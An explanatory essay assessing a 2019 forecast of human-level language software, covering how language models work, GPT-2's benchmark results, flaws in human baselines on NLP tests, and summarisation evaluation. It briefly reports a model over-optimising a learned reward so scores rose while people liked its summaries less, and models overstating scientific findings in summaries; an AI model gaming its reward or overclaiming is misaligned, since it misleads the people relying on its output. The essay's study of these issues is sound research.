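# Whether human-level language processing can be built within twenty years, and whether it would be general intelligence

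## What was claimed in 2019

Natural language processing is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that read and write human languages. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) lists the tasks that researchers in the field have taken on over some sixty years: translating text, summarising documents, answering questions from them, and conversing with people while following their instructions. In February 2019 the company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could do a little of each after being trained only to continue text. The announcement made the old question of how soon a program might handle language as well as a person does more pressing.

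Later that year Matthew Barnett posted a short argument about it on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He thought that software like GPT-2, but far more powerful and with human-level ability in natural language, would probably exist within twenty years. He would call such software a general intelligence because working with language is a rich, real-world task. He expected it not to be very dangerous because it would lack the capacity for "world-optimization", a term he left undefined. The term most naturally means choosing outputs because they are predicted to bring about some outcome in the world.

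Barnett's post uses a price from a replication of GPT-2. *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (Mitchell, 2019) reports that two graduate students at Brown University released the replication in August 2019, so the post dates from that month at the earliest. His twenty years therefore end in the second half of 2039.

Barnett offered the argument as a sketch, based on a few heuristics that he said together "weakly" implied the thesis. He did not want to defend each one before judges intent on finding flaws. His stated target was the view that general intelligence has a negligible chance of emerging within the next few decades. Refuting that view is much easier than establishing his own thesis, which calls human-level language software likely, because a chance can be well above negligible and still be far from likely. Not all sceptics of the period held the view he attacked. The essay *Thoughts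 on short timelines*, for example, disputes a 10% chance of artificial general intelligence within ten years, and a reader could accept both that essay and Barnett's post.

Experts were already moving toward his view. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* gave even odds that an AI would write a New York Times bestselling novel by 2034. Respondents in 2016 had put the same milestone at 2059.

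### How a language model works

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Mitchell, a computer scientist, explains the simplest kind with a joke program from the Santa Fe Institute in the 1990s, which generated fake titles for scientific papers from a table of word pairs. In her example sentence, "the" occurs five times and is followed by "laws" twice, so the table gives "laws" a probability of two in five after "the". By choosing each next word this way, the program can produce "The Laws Governing the Capacity to Evolve", a plausible title that appears nowhere in the original. Its longer output became nonsense within several words, as one would expect when each word is chosen based only on the one before it.

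Modern language models look back much further. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each taken in the light of everything before it:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", and each s is a token, the unit of text the model reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of one. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and can process up to 1,024 tokens at once.

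A neural network computes the probabilities, because no table could hold one for every possible run of a thousand tokens. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, which Serrano and colleagues compare to knobs on a box. During training, the network receives a stretch of real text with the next token hidden and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the correct token more probable. After very many repetitions, the predictions become good. Any text can be used without labeling, because it already contains the tokens to be predicted.

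GPT-2 is a Transformer, a neural network design introduced in 2017. For each token, each layer of a Transformer language model calculates how much weight to give each earlier token, and mixes in information from those tokens accordingly. During training, the model can do this for all the tokens in a passage at once, which lets many chips share the work. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text.

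Such a program might learn to do more than finish sentences, because predicting text well can require knowing facts and how to do tasks. Serrano and colleagues give the example of a sentence that breaks off before the year in which the Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence. Any year would make a fluent ending, but a good prediction needs the right one. Web pages also contain worked examples of whole tasks. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GPT-2, includes examples from the model's training text where a writer quotes a French sentence and then translates it into English. A model that predicts such passages well has to some extent learned to translate.

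A network that has had only this training is a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training is further training that turns a base model into an assistant by rewarding either the responses that people prefer or completed tasks. An agent is a system that repeatedly chooses an action and observes the result to reach a goal. GPT-2 was a base model, and Barnett's forecast describes a more powerful version of it. Assistants reached the public in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, three years into Barnett's twenty-year forecast.

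### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To keep the quality up, OpenAI used only pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had approved of. It then ran the model on standard tests without training it on the tests' examples. The figures for human performance below come from OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), except the one for questions about a document, which comes from Radford and colleagues.

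| Test | What it asks for | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | the missing word, out of ten choices | 93.3% | 96% |
| Children's Book Test, names | the same, for names | 89.1% | 92% |
| Winograd schemas | what a pronoun refers to | 70.7% | over 92% |
| LAMBADA | the last word of a passage that needs long context | 63.2% | over 95% |
| CoQA | answers in a conversation about a document (score out of 100) | 55 | 89 |

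The model came closest to human performance at filling a gap in a story, the test most like its training. It did far worse on the tasks that Barnett had in mind. To get a summary of a news article, Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" after the text and let the model continue. The model's summaries averaged 21.4 points on the usual measure, which counts overlap with a reference summary. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, and the article's first three sentences scored 31.6. The model's summaries also got details wrong, such as the number of cars in a crash. Its translation from English into French was slightly worse than word-by-word substitution from a bilingual word list. Radford and colleagues judged the model's performance without task-specific training "far from use-able" in practice.

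GPT-2 correctly answered 4.1% of factual questions when it had no document to consult, compared with 30 to 50% for systems that could look things up. But the answers to which it gave a higher probability were more likely to be right, and among the 1% with the highest probability, 63% were correct.

The model's free writing caught the public's attention. OpenAI reported that the model could stay coherent for a page or more, and that about half of its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. It could do badly on technical subjects. It repeated itself, changed the subject without warning and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Mitchell gave a half-size version of the model a false statement about vaccines and autism. After several tries, it produced an articulate passage supporting the statement, but the same passage went on to say that vaccines may not cause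 autism.

Even the better scores are somewhat inflated. In the Winograd test, a program has to say, for instance, whether "they" in "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators" refers to the lions or the zebras. A group at the Allen Institute for AI noticed that some of these sentences give away the answer, because "lions" appears near "predators" more often than "zebras" does. When the group wrote new items without such clues, Mitchell reports, GPT-2's score fell to 51%, no better than guessing.

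So GPT-2 was far from what Barnett had forecast, but the trend made his forecast more than a guess. Radford and colleagues had trained four models of increasing size, the smallest with 117 million parameters, and larger models tended to perform better across the tasks. The smallest answered no more than 1% of the factual questions correctly, and GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many. GPT-2's predictions were also still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

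### The four supporting claims

Barnett first claimed that current techniques could reach human-level performance given enough computing power. He argued that a sufficiently complicated recurrent neural network (an older design than the Transformer) can in principle carry out any computation. This is true but nearly worthless as evidence, because it leaves open whether training would ever find the right settings. Barnett half admitted this when he called the point trivial. His stronger argument was practical. Existing models could already summarise, complete paragraphs and converse in a rudimentary way, and he saw no fundamental obstacle to their reaching human level on the same tasks with more compute and data. He concluded that someone with enough money could buy such a system in 2019.

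OpenAI's announcement had made a similar but weaker prediction, that performance on these tasks would increase further with more compute and data. It did not predict human-level performance. Mitchell, writing in November 2019, said she would bet against more layers and better data being enough to produce a computer that converses like the one in *Star Trek*. She thought people understand sentences using mental models of the world, which GPT-2 lacked. But she acknowledged that speech recognition had become very accurate using statistics alone, to the surprise of many, and that conversation might go the same way. The main disagreement in 2019 was whether more compute and data would be enough for human-level conversation, and no one could settle it by examining GPT-2.

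Barnett claimed that the cost of training such systems would fall about tenfold over the coming decades. He gave little support for this beyond the fact that he followed hardware trends and his guess that specialised chips would continue them.

He then estimated that the hardware for a human-level system would cost less than five billion dollars at 2019 prices, and perhaps less than one billion. He started from *OpenGPT-2*, in which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues replicated GPT-2 using computing time they valued at about $50,000. He scaled that figure up to a network with as many parameters as there are synapses in the human brain, using a high estimate of the number of synapses.

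Barnett's last point was the financial incentive. Many jobs consist of writing papers and memos or summarising text, so he thought a program that could do this work would repay an investment of several billion dollars. By comparison, he said, governments had spent $150 billion on the International Space Station for a less direct return.

All four claims support the conclusion that someone will build human-level language processing, but some matter more than others. If current techniques could not reach human level at any price, the falling costs and the size of the market would be mostly irrelevant. The tenfold fall in cost is an input to the five-billion estimate and adds little separate support. None of the four claims supports Barnett's two other conclusions, about generality and danger, and he argues for each in only a single clause.

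### Three separate questions

The post's prediction involves three separate questions: whether anyone has built human-level language software, whether it is a general intelligence, and whether it is dangerous. The post could be right about some of these and wrong about others.

Mitchell raised the possibility that a program might converse successfully without understanding anything. If that happened, Barnett would have been right about the software, but a reader who thinks intelligence requires understanding would still not call it intelligent. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires only competence across many kinds of cognitive task would look at what the program could do with an unfamiliar problem or a picture.

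A system can also be dangerous without being general. Nobody thought GPT-2 was a general intelligence, yet OpenAI held back the full version until November 2019 for fear that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonation and spam. Barnett's reason for calm does not apply to that kind of harm, which comes from the user's aims. His reason concerns a system that pursues outcomes of its own, and whether it holds depends heavily on what counts as "the system". It might hold for a base model that continues text but fail for an agent that a company has made from the same model by post-training. Commenters on his post argued that human-level language would bring human-level programming, and with it rapid self-improvement. He agreed about the programming but doubted that rapid self-improvement would follow.

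Whether anyone has built human-level language processing depends on which people the software has to match, and the post does not specify this. Radford, who had thought himself good at trivia, tried 100 of the factual questions under the same conditions as GPT-2 and got 14 right, or 17 counting three he felt he should have known. If he were the standard, a model that answered a fifth of them correctly would have been superhuman. Barnett also kept revising his forecast, and in *Forecasting progress in language models* he later brought the expected date forward to the mid-2020s.

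## Choosing the human standard

In early July 2019, a few weeks before Barnett's post, a program outscored people by 88.4 to 87.1 on GLUE, a prominent set of nine tests of English. In *SuperGLUE*, the group behind GLUE (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) concluded from this that GLUE could no longer measure progress, and released a harder set of tests.

The human score of 87.1 came from crowd workers, members of the public paid to do small online tasks, who had practised each test on twenty examples. Other people, or the same people under other conditions, would have scored differently.

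### Which people, under what conditions

One of GLUE's tests asks whether a sentence is grammatical. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), the source of GLUE's human score, reports that crowd workers scored 66.4 on this test, where guessing earns 0 and a perfect performance earns 100. Linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study. Whether a program that scored 69 would be above human level therefore depends on which group sets the standard.

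Harder tests use specialists as the human standard. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in the field average about 70% on one set of graduate-level science questions. The most demanding standard is the best individual's performance. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in planning AI experiments, has at least two experienced researchers attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the standard. There may be no single researcher who could meet that standard on every task, so a system could outperform each of them overall and still fall short of it.

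*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a more ordinary group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Romero and colleagues would go further and measure against the whole world's population.

The human standard also depends on how much time people get and what tools they can use. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where AI systems build AI agents for business tasks, two people attempt each task with a soft limit of four hours. They may use an AI coding assistant, so the systems are being compared with people who have AI help available. The researchers in *TasteVal* could also have a model write their code, but they had to design the experiments and interpret the results without AI help.

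Then there is the question of how to combine people's answers. Suppose five people each get a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their average score is 80%. But the answer that most of them give is right 94% of the time:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.942

Real people tend to get the same questions wrong, so in practice the gain from majority voting is smaller. Still, a human score obtained by majority vote reflects a group's performance, and most individuals would score lower.

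### Where the human scores came from

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a run of words in the paragraph. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues traced the origin of its human score in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. At least three crowd workers answered each test question, for $9 an hour and at a suggested pace of 24 seconds a question. SQuAD's makers then treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the others' answers as correct. A worker who marked slightly different words from the others could be counted as wrong, so the method probably understates how well people read. SQuAD 2.0 added questions that the paragraph does not answer, and its human score came from a vote among nearly five workers per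 question.

In July 2017 the best program had an F1 score of 84.7 on SQuAD, and people had 91.2. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. By May 2019 programs had almost caught up with people on SQuAD 2.0. By 2023 the best programs led people by 8.3 points on the original SQuAD and 4.1 on SQuAD 2.0, counting only answers that exactly matched a reference answer.

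For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman paid workers about $17 an hour and turned away anyone who got less than 65% of the practice examples right. Five workers labelled each item in a sample of up to 500 per test, and the majority answer counted. Nangia and Bowman called the resulting human score of 87.1 conservative because their workers were not experts and had little training.

The language model BERT had scored 80.5 by then, but it was ahead of people on three of the nine tests. Its widest lead was in judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, where its F1 was 72.1 and theirs was 59.5. BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs for this test. When Nangia and Bowman trained it on only 500, its score fell to 51.2, below the human score. They also found it hard to write short instructions that matched the official labels, so part of BERT's advantage probably came from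 learning how this dataset's labellers tended to answer.

GLUE also included a diagnostic set of sentence pairs, which experts wrote to test particular constructions and kinds of knowledge. People averaged 0.80 on it and the best models 0.42. On some constructions the models scored at or below chance. So the programs that passed people on the overall score in 2019 still could not reliably work out what follows from a sentence.

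SuperGLUE, the replacement, had eight main tests, chosen so that most college-educated English speakers could solve them. People scored 89.8, and the best version of BERT that Wang and colleagues tried scored 71.5. By 2023 people had fallen to eighth place on the public ranking. The top-ranked system scored −0.4 on the diagnostic set, where guessing scores 0 and people scored about 77. The low score may only mean that the system's developers did not try to do well on the diagnostic set, since it does not count towards the ranking.

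The systems at the top of these rankings had extra training for each test. ChatGPT, which had none, did much worse when researchers tested it in early 2023. On a SuperGLUE test of choosing between two possible causes or effects of an event, it was right 58% of the time, while people scored 100%. Barnett had in mind one program with a general ability in language, so a separately trained system for each test would not fulfill his forecast, even if every one of them beat people.

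### Four ways a win can mislead

A program can succeed by using a shortcut, a pattern that happens to give the right answer on most test items. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested whether the leading programs on SQuAD were doing this. They added one irrelevant sentence to the end of each paragraph. To write it, they swapped the question's key words for similar ones, invented an answer and turned the result into a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the true answer.

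Jia and Liang gave a program a paragraph saying that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. The program answered correctly. When they added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," it changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

When Jia and Liang picked the most damaging of several such sentences for each question, the average F1 of sixteen programs fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Picking the worst of several lowers people's scores too, so a fairer comparison uses one sentence picked at random. On that version, the programs' average still fell to about 47, while people's fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. The programs had largely been looking for a sentence that resembled the question. All sixteen are now obsolete, but any system can be tested by changing the items in a way that people hardly notice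 and comparing how much its score and theirs fall.

A program's training data may also have included the test items. Declerck and colleagues describe an experiment on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions that the language model BART had to answer from memory. BART got 76% right on one part of the test, but under 2% on questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. The unseen questions may also have been harder, but that could hardly explain most of such a large gap.

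The official answers may also be wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets are wrong. Correcting them did not change the ranking of the models, so the errors are less of a concern for comparing models with each other than for comparing them with people. Errors can also hide failures, because a model's real mistakes are hard to distinguish from faulty items. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up items from fifteen benchmarks and found that the leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school maths problems.

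Some benchmark questions may have no right answer. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people items from nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, morality and what other people believe. The participants' answers matched the benchmarks' labels 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they matched 45% of the time, while random guessing would have matched 50%. A program that agreed with every label on that test would judge the remarks quite differently from most people.

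Finally, the human score may be too low. Declerck and colleagues found that the workers behind one SuperGLUE reading test had earned $3.60 an hour, and suggested that the low pay was one reason programs beat them so easily. On another test, BoolQ, people answered only 100 of the 3,245 questions that the programs answered. They scored 89.0 and the best program scored 92.4. With 100 questions, luck alone can easily move a score of 89 by six points in either direction, so the program's higher score doesn't show that it is better than people at the test.

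People score only 80% on the SuperGLUE test that asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. At a conference in Copenhagen, Declerck and colleagues put six of its items to 25 participants. One item pairs "Fall asleep" with "She fell to pieces after she lost her work", and the official answer is that "fall" has the same sense in both. Seventeen participants disagreed, and a majority went against the official answer on three of the six items. Six items are too few to judge the whole test, but they make it doubtful that people get a fifth of it wrong because they misunderstand the sentences. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no good evidence either that language models were superhuman or that people were still ahead.

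### How a worse reader can win

If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, a perfect reader disagrees with every wrong label and scores 1 − *e*. At the 3.3% above, that score is 96.7%.

People fall below this ceiling, because they also make mistakes of their own. If a person reads a yes-or-no item correctly with probability *a*, the expected score is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

The second part covers the items where a misreading happens to match a wrong label.

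A model can do better than this if the labellers made consistent errors. Declerck and colleagues noticed such a pattern in CommitmentBank, one of the SuperGLUE tests. If a speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it", the label for "they should abolish it" is usually "false", although the speaker's opinion does not settle whether they should. A careful reader may hesitate over such an item, but a model trained on the labels learns to answer "false".

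In a hypothetical test of 1,000 yes-or-no items, 100 labels are wrong, 80 of them because of one such habit. The person in the table reads 95% of items correctly. The model follows the habit wherever it applies and reads 94% of the other items correctly.

| Reader | Matches among 900 correct labels | Matches among 100 wrong labels | Score | Items truly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 900 | 0 | 90.0% | 1,000 |
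| Person | 855 | 5 | 86.0% | 950 |
| Model | 846 | 81 | 92.7% | 865 |

The model scores almost seven points higher than the person but gets 85 fewer items right. It also outscores the perfect reader, which is a useful warning sign because a score above 1 − *e* means that some of the model's answers match errors in the answer key.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the GLUE items on which all five workers agreed, people's lead over BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. Part of that growth is automatic, since choosing items on which people agree favours people. But one of the largest shifts came on the Quora test, where the labels had been hard to explain. BERT's lead over people there shrank from 12.6 points to 3.9. Declerck and colleagues also cite *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) for the finding that models pick up signals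 specific to individual labellers.

### The Winograd schemas

The Winograd schema, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed as a test in 2010, was supposed to avoid these problems. It is named after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is replaced with "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so it seemed that a reader must know something about councils, demonstrators and permits to tell who "they" are.

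Each of Levesque's schemas is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the program gets one of the pair at random. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% in the long run. Levesque also excluded sentences that simple word association can solve, such as the one about lions and zebras given to GPT-2. He thought the schemas would test understanding better than Turing's test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in conversation.

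*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how programs came close to human scores on the schemas. Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, could write only about three an hour. At a competition in 2016, the best of six programs got 58% on a preliminary round of pronoun problems taken mostly from books. In 2018, systems based on BERT still did no better than always giving the most common answer. In May 2019, a language model with further training on pronoun problems reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences. Another reached 90.1% that November, compared with around 95% for people.

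Hardly anyone who had worked on the schemas concluded that machines now had common sense. Kocijan and colleagues, who included several of the test's creators, did not. The objections predated the success, which weakens any charge that these researchers changed the standard after machines met it. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, guessed that a smart graduate student could crack it with the right resources, and a graduate student, Kocijan, did write the first program to do much better than chance.

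Some of the sentences were also flawed: word association was enough to solve 37 of the 273, despite the ban. A group led by Elazar found in 2021 that existing models scored significantly lower when it marked more strictly and controlled for such clues and for what the models had picked up in training. The test was narrow, too, because a model might use the fact that big things do not fit into small containers to interpret a pronoun but be unable to use it to plan how to pack a suitcase.

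Kocijan and colleagues concluded that their basic mistake was assuming that a program must solve the problem as people do. People seem to need common sense to resolve these pronouns, but a machine might not. So the high scores did not show whether the models had common sense, and they gave no reason to think that later models lack it.

### Better human baselines

By 2025 researchers thought human scores should be measured as carefully as models' scores. A review that year by Wei and colleagues, cited by Romero and colleagues, found that human baselines often relied on small samples of whoever was available, that people and models were often tested on different items, and that many studies gave no margin of error.

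*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers also have to justify any difference in how they summarise the human and model results, such as comparing one run of a model with a vote of five people.

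Ying and colleagues recommend collecting the reference answers from people, including their disagreements and doubts. But they limit this advice to tests of whether a system is human-like, meaning that its judgements, uncertainty and errors resemble people's. A human-level system only has to perform as well as people do. Barnett's forecast is about human-level performance, so a program that never made a typically human mistake would not be evidence against his forecast.

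Romero and colleagues want to replace the single human average with a scale. An item's level is −log_B(*p*), where *p* is the share of the world's population that would get it right and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, an item that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. The scale would show how rare a system's ability is among people, instead of only whether it beats a particular group. Its weakness is that it depends partly on a language model's estimates. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues have the model estimate *p* from the results of the groups that did take the tests.

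### Setting a fair standard

Barnett's post suggests two standards. "Human-level ability in natural language" most naturally refers to the ability of fluent adults with an ordinary education. But his economic argument is about programs that write memos and summaries for money, and an employer would compare such a program with people who do that for a living. The second standard is harder to meet, and crowd workers in a hurry meet neither standard.

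1. Choose the group that fits the claim before any model takes the test, and recruit a proper sample of it.
2. Give people and models the same items, instructions and tools. Allow people realistic time, train them, pay them enough to try hard, and say whether they may use AI.
3. Write new items and keep them private until the test is over. Check that no program can answer them from a fragment, such as the question without its passage.
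4. Have several careful people answer each item independently and discuss the disputed ones. Correct or remove faulty items, estimate the share of wrong labels that remains, and distrust any score above the ceiling.
5. Report the spread of individual scores and the margin of error as well as the average. If the human score comes from a vote, say so.
6. Repeat the test with small changes that barely affect people, such as an irrelevant sentence, and compare how far each side falls.

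## Testing summarisation and question answering

An article has many good summaries, so a summary can't be marked against a single answer key the way a pronoun test can. Anyone comparing a program's summaries with people's must first decide how to score them, and a bad choice can make the comparison meaningless.

### Counting shared words

The usual method comes from *ROUGE* (2004), which introduced several measures that count the words and word sequences a program's summary shares with a person's summary of the same text. The simplest, ROUGE-1, is the share of the words in the person's summary that also appear in the program's. ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. GPT-2's 21.4 points on news articles were an average of such measures.

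Suppose a person's summary is "The company fired the manager after the audit." One program writes, "The manager fired the company after the audit." All eight words match, so its ROUGE-1 score is 100%, and five of the seven word pairs match, so its ROUGE-2 score is 71%. Another program writes, "An executive lost his job once inspectors had checked his employer's books." This summary scores zero on both measures, although it is accurate and the first one reverses who fired whom.

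Most real summaries fall between these extremes, so averaging ROUGE over many articles can still separate bad systems from decent ones. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, compared it with human ratings of news summaries. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, a version of ROUGE ranked systems for relevance much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). On BBC articles, systems with higher ROUGE scores tended to be less faithful, meaning that their summaries more often said things the article didn't support (a correlation of −0.27).

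The BBC result was mostly due to poor reference summaries. Each was the bold text at the top of the article, and raters judged only 37% of them faithful. When Zhang and colleagues hired freelance writers to produce better summaries, ROUGE scores matched human judgments much more closely.

ROUGE becomes less useful as summaries improve, so better references solve only part of the problem. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) measured how often ROUGE gave the higher score to the summary that human judges preferred from a pair. This happened about 57% of the time for summaries from an ordinary model, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, for summaries from the paper's best kind of model.

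### Training on human preferences

The alternative is to show people two summaries and ask which is better. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used such judgements both to train a model and to test it. They collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries.

They then trained a reward model, a network that reads a post and a summary and computes a score *r*. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a person prefers summary A to summary B:

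P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

In the last step, a language model writes summaries and receives a reward for each. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, makes highly rewarded summaries more probable. The reward is

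R = r − β log(p_new / p_old)

where p_new is the probability that the model now assigns to the summary, p_old is the probability that it assigned before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of summary on which people trained the reward model. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened it too far, the reward model predicted better and better summaries while people liked them less and less.

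In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit writers' own. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the writers' summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a version with 6.7 billion parameters about 65% of the time.

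So a program was outperforming people at summarisation within about a year of Barnett's post, but the people were unpaid Reddit users adding a summary line to their own posts. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, a later paper from much the same team, concede that these summaries are often not good. Reddit users are perhaps close to the fluent adults of Barnett's weaker standard, though they were hardly writing as carefully as they could.

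### Models against paid writers

Zhang and colleagues set a harder standard. They used a qualifying round to choose six freelancers with experience of writing blog posts or product descriptions, and paid them $4 for each summary of about 50 words, which took 12 to 15 minutes. They tested these summaries against those of Instruct Davinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. Six judges, including one of the freelancers, compared 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which was which.

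Overall, the judges preferred the model's and the writers' summaries equally often, but they hardly agreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When asked which summary contained more facts, they agreed more, at 0.32, and chose the writers' summaries 51.1% of the time. The even overall result, with so little agreement, mostly shows that neither side was clearly better and the winner depended on taste.

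The model's summaries also copied longer runs of words from the article than the writers' did, averaging about 12 words rather than about two. Copying is a safe way to keep a summary faithful, and separate raters judged 98% of the model's summaries faithful and 93% of the writers'. Copying would be less useful for a memo that has to combine several documents.

Another result from the same study bears on Barnett's claim that existing techniques needed only more compute and data. The 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 summarised poorly without post-training or examples to follow. Its summary of an article about a handbag made a false claim about the bag's price, then added a question about the article's main idea. A post-trained model with an estimated 350 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the size, scored 4.02 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 2.65 for GPT-3. Barnett was right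 that programs like GPT-2 could reach the level of paid writers on this task, but he had not mentioned post-training, which made the most difference. Giving the large model five worked examples closed much of the gap, so it had at least part of the ability before any post-training.

### Books

Summarising a novel is a different test from summarising a news article, because a detail on page 20 may only matter on page 300. Wu and colleagues worked with a model that could read only 2,048 tokens at once, so they had it summarise short sections of a book, then summarise the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. They chose the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too new to be in the model's training text. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's summaries and the models'.

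Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as did some human summaries. On average, the model's summaries were clearly worse than people's. They tended to list events without connecting them, and some contained errors because the model saw only one section at a time. In one section of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model reported a proposal of marriage.

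By 2024, models could take in far more text at once. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 new novels, and had them check 3,158 claims from five models' summaries of the books. The readers judged 91% of the claims from the best model, Claude 3 Opus, faithful. The other four models scored between 69% and 78%.

A summary by Claude 3 Opus contained about 23 claims, so at this rate about two were not fully right. The book partly supported most of those, and only 2% of the model's claims were plainly false. Readers also complained that summaries left out important events and gave too much weight to the ending. Counting faithful claims does not measure either problem.

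Kim and colleagues' 91% cannot be compared with a human score, because they did not have people write summaries for comparison. A person who summarises a 400-page novel from memory would make mistakes too. The study also shows how hard such summaries are to check. Human checking cost about $40 a summary, and readers could refute half of the false claims only by piecing together indirect evidence. Claude 3 Opus itself, given the whole book and one claim to verify, was too unreliable at spotting false claims to replace the readers.

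### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can also mislead without inventing anything. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for summaries whose conclusions were broader than those of the original research. One abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug in its summary as effective and safe for such patients. The summary omitted the doses and the 26-week period, and effectively turned a trial result into medical advice.

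Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the limits on whom it applied to, changed a past result into a present fact, or turned a finding into a recommendation. The table gives the number of broad conclusions for 100 medical abstracts, with a plain request and with one telling the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
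|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may cause it, just as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. They also suspect that human raters reward confident answers during post-training, which would be a side effect of the method that had improved summaries in 2020.

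The Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts in how many broad conclusions they drew. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a newer version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, drew 40 to the abstracts' 20, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries by the specialists who write for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek generalised significantly more than the articles did, while the specialists did not. The odds ratio for the models relative to the specialists was 4.85, but the difference in frequency is smaller than that number may suggest. If 30% of the specialists' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, about two-thirds of the models' would have, a little more than double.

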